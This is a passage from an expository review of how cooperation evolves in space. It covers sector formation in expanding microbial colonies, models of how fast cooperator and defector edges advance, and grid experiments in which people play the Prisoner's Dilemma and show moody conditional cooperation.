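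A round colony keeps several sectors because its circumference grows in proportion to its radius, which carries the boundaries apart faster than they wander towards each other. In the bacterial colonies, the typical sideways displacement of a boundary grew as the distance covered to the power 0.65, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary random walk. Hallatschek and colleagues attribute this to the rough edge of the colony, which tilts the boundaries. Yeast colonies had straighter boundaries and kept more sectors.

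Drift at the edge can spread a harmful mutation for a while. Hallatschek and Nelson found that such a mutant cannot hold a sector permanently, whereas the sector of a faster-growing strain widens. Cooperators are at a disadvantage inside a mixed patch, so they need luck to fill a stretch of the edge. Once they have filled one, they grow faster than the defectors in the next sector, and their own sector can widen.

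### The speed of cooperators and defectors

Van Dyken and colleagues describe the growing edge with the standard equation for an expanding population. Let b and c be the benefit and cost as fractions of the growth rate that a defector has among other defectors, which is W. If cells spread locally at a rate D, an edge held by one strategy advances at the speed

- 2√(DW(1 + b − c)) for cooperators;
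- 2√(DW) for defectors.

Cooperators advance faster than defectors whenever b is greater than c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, they advance 18% faster. If each strain spreads at its own speed in all directions, the boundary of the cooperators' sector moves sideways by √(b − c) units, or 0.63 here, for every unit that the defectors' edge advances. This estimate ignores the sugar that defectors near the boundary take from cooperators.

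Defectors can still invade cooperators from behind, because they grow faster inside any patch that contains both. The defectors' wave moves at 2√(DWc), about a quarter of the speed of the cooperators' edge in the example. Cooperators at the edge stay ahead of this wave if c is less than (1 + b)/2.

That second condition is not specific to cooperation. It can hold even if b is negative, so a strain that harms its neighbours could also outrun its rivals if it happened to take the edge. Competition between neighbouring sectors, however, favours cooperators in particular, because the strategy whose members grow faster together has the advantage.

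Van Dyken and colleagues checked this with simulations in which each site held up to 50 individuals and a tenth of the individuals started as cooperators. On a strip one site wide, where there is no neighbouring sector to overtake, cooperators did no better than equally fit individuals would have, and they did worse as the cost of cooperating rose. On a strip 25 sites wide, cooperators held the edge much more often.

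### Empty ground and full grids

On a full grid, one strategy can gain a cell only if the other loses it. At a growing edge, both can gain at once, and the faster one ends up with the larger share. The condition for success therefore looks much easier to meet at a growing edge. Under death-birth updating with weak selection, cooperators on a full grid need b/c to exceed the number of neighbours, while a sector of cooperators at a growing edge needs only b greater than c to overtake its neighbour. But this comparison of speeds begins after the sectors have formed, and Van Dyken and colleagues did not derive the conditions under which drift can create a cooperators' sector against selection.

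In *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013) followed yeast expanding through separate local populations linked by migration. Cooperators became more common at the front and outran an invading wave of defectors. In the accompanying theory, *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions* (Korolev, 2013), selection depends on how crowded a place is as well as on the strains' shares. A mixed front can then split into a wave of cooperators followed by a wave of defectors. Cooperators can gain at the front without overtaking a neighbouring sector, unlike in the model of Van Dyken and colleagues.

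However, an expanding colony does not always favour cooperators. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* spreads over surfaces by cooperative swarming. In *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Luo, Lu and colleagues grew it through repeated cycles of expansion. Cheaters invaded on solid surfaces but not in mixed liquid, the opposite of the yeast result. The outcome therefore depends on how cells cooperate as well as whether the population spreads.

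Even in yeast, cooperators' advantage lasts only while there is empty space to settle. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016), in *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation*, found in a simulation that defectors can create that space. Individuals on their eight-neighbour grid could reproduce only if someone nearby produced enough of a shared good, and mutations changed how much each produced. Defectors invaded cooperators and then died out for lack of the good, leaving empty cells for other cooperators to settle. This produced travelling waves, with cooperators in front and defectors behind.

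With a benefit of 10 per unit of the good, production was highest when a unit cost 1.5 or less, and low when it cost between 2 and 3. Above 3, production rose again as the cost increased, because defectors spread faster and emptied cells sooner. This mechanism requires defectors to die without cooperators. Van Dyken and colleagues' defectors could live alone, so they would not empty the ground this way.

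### Three experiments with people

Traulsen and two research groups in Spain put people on virtual grids, where each participant chose one action per round against all neighbours and then saw what those neighbours had done and earned. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 students in groups of 16. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students near Madrid on one larger grid. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a grid of 625 people with a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others. The table describes the fixed grids, all of which had their opposite edges joined.

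| Experiment | Grid | Payoffs T, R, P, S | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 × 4, four neighbours, 15 groups | 40, 30, 10, 0 cents | 70% | still changing when the game ended after 25 rounds |
| Grujić and colleagues | 13 × 13, eight neighbours | 10, 7, 0, 0 cents | above 50% | about 20% from round 25 or so |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 25 × 25, four neighbours | T-only game | about 60% | about 35% |

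The cooperation figures in the last row come from *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data and reported the same decline on the uneven network.

Fixed neighbours did not help cooperation in the first two experiments either. Traulsen and colleagues gave the players in ten of their 25 groups new neighbours every round. Cooperation in these groups started at 70.6% and followed nearly the same course as on the fixed grids. Grujić and colleagues had the same 169 people play 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with neighbours reshuffled every round, and 58 on a new fixed grid. With reshuffling, cooperation stayed at about 20% throughout. On the second fixed grid it started at only 32% and declined sooner, which suggests the players had learned from the earlier rounds.

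Twenty-five rounds may be too few to see a benefit. In *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, simulated players who sometimes changed strategy at random earned more over 25 rounds than players who never did, so the students in the experiment may have had a reason to keep experimenting. In a version with self-play, payoffs began to recover only after about 40 rounds, and the comment recommends running at least 60. The fixed grids in Madrid lasted 47 and 58 rounds, and cooperation did not recover on either.

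### Did players copy the best neighbour?

Under copy-the-best, the Madrid payoffs should favour cooperators. With R scaled to 1, T is 10/7 (about 1.43), which is below 3/2, the value at which a two-by-two block of cooperators stops growing. When Grujić and colleagues simulated the rule on a 13 × 13 grid, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting conditions, and never settled near the 20% that people produced.

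In the first rounds of Traulsen and colleagues' game, 62% of players' choices nonetheless matched the rule, and the match improved as the game went on. But a defector is nearly always the highest scorer in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defects for any reason appears to be copying the best neighbour.

To measure this effect, Grujić and colleagues kept each player's sequence of moves and shuffled the players' positions on the grid a thousand times. The real data matched copy-the-best just over 70% of the time, and the shuffled data matched it about as often. After the game, no participant reported copying the best neighbour. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, ran the same test on the data from the 400 students. The match was above chance by a small but significant margin.

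Players also switched moves when they had nobody to copy because all four neighbours had made the same move as they had. Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators in this position switched 28% of the time, though they had only 45 such cases, and defectors switched 25% of the time. If each member of a two-by-two block kept cooperating with a probability of 72%, the block would survive a round intact only 27% of the time, and a three-by-three block only 5%. Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters of cooperators. In their simulations, which included random choices at the measured rate, the level of cooperation was nearly the same with fixed and reshuffled neighbours.

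### Moody conditional cooperation

Some of these apparently random changes follow a pattern. Grujić and colleagues found that a player's next move depended on the player's own last move and on how many neighbours had cooperated. A player who had just cooperated was more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. On the second fixed grid, the chance of cooperating again was above one half when at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation.

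On the second grid, 91 of the 169 players fitted this description. Another 69 always or nearly always defected, and only nine always or nearly always cooperated. These nine had an average of 1.33 neighbours of their own type, compared with 0.39 expected by chance, but nine people are too few to show whether cooperators form clusters.

The 400 students' choices depended on their own last move in the same way. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found this dependence and concluded that people consider their neighbours' actions but not their payoffs. Under such a rule, a cluster of cooperators cannot spread by earning more. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulations with a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators gave the same level of cooperation on a network as in a well-mixed population.

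The two sets of data differ on the effect of reshuffling neighbours. In Madrid, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to do so again when more of their neighbours cooperated, perhaps because they would not meet those neighbours again. The students in the 16-player groups responded in the same way whether or not their neighbours changed. They had no earlier game to learn from, whereas the Madrid players had already played 47 rounds on a fixed grid.

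### When the benefit is large enough

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found that cooperation stayed high and stable on a fixed network when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours k. Cooperation decayed when b/c was equal to k or lower, and also when the players changed neighbours.

Most of these findings agree with the earlier results. In Traulsen and colleagues' game, defecting always gains a player 10 cents, and a cooperating neighbour is worth 30 cents more than a defecting one, so b/c is 3. That is below the exact threshold under death-birth updating, which is 7 for a group of only 16 players with four neighbours each. The Madrid payoffs have no b/c ratio, so the general condition σR + S > T + σP applies instead. With eight neighbours, σ is at most 9/7, or about 1.29, while T is 1.43, so the rule predicts that the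 grid won't help cooperators there either.

The result from the grid of 625 people is harder to reconcile with the rule. With four neighbours, σ is about 5/3, so the rule would favour cooperators at the temptation used in Madrid. Cooperation on the 625-person grid fell to 35%, which the rule would explain only if the temptation there was above 5/3.

The rule's success in Rand and colleagues' experiment does not show that people copy higher scorers, as the theory assumes they do. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) simulated 100 players with two neighbours each, who instead tended to repeat a move that had scored well enough for them. A fixed network raised cooperation when b/c was 6 but not when it was 2, in line with the experiments.

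A fixed network also lets neighbours reward and punish each other over many rounds. Reshuffling prevents this and breaks up any clusters, so if fixed players cooperate more than reshuffled ones, either repeated play or clustering could be the reason. Repeated play may matter more with two neighbours than with eight, because each player's response is aimed at fewer people.

### Choosing the starting arrangement

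People in the grid experiments chose their own first moves, and the yeast colonies started from mixed drops. The experimenters did not arrange the cooperators and defectors in either case, so the results cannot show whether a straight border advances where a small patch fails to spread.

*Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations* (2024) describes a method that uses light to set where in a yeast population the cells cooperate. It also gives a reason why a yeast patch may not behave like one on a grid. Nutrient gradients in a growing microbial colony extend over a few hundred micrometres, so the sugar from one cell can reach many more cells than the eight neighbours it would have on a grid. The critical size of a patch would then depend on how far the sugar spreads and how quickly cells take it up, as well as on b and c.
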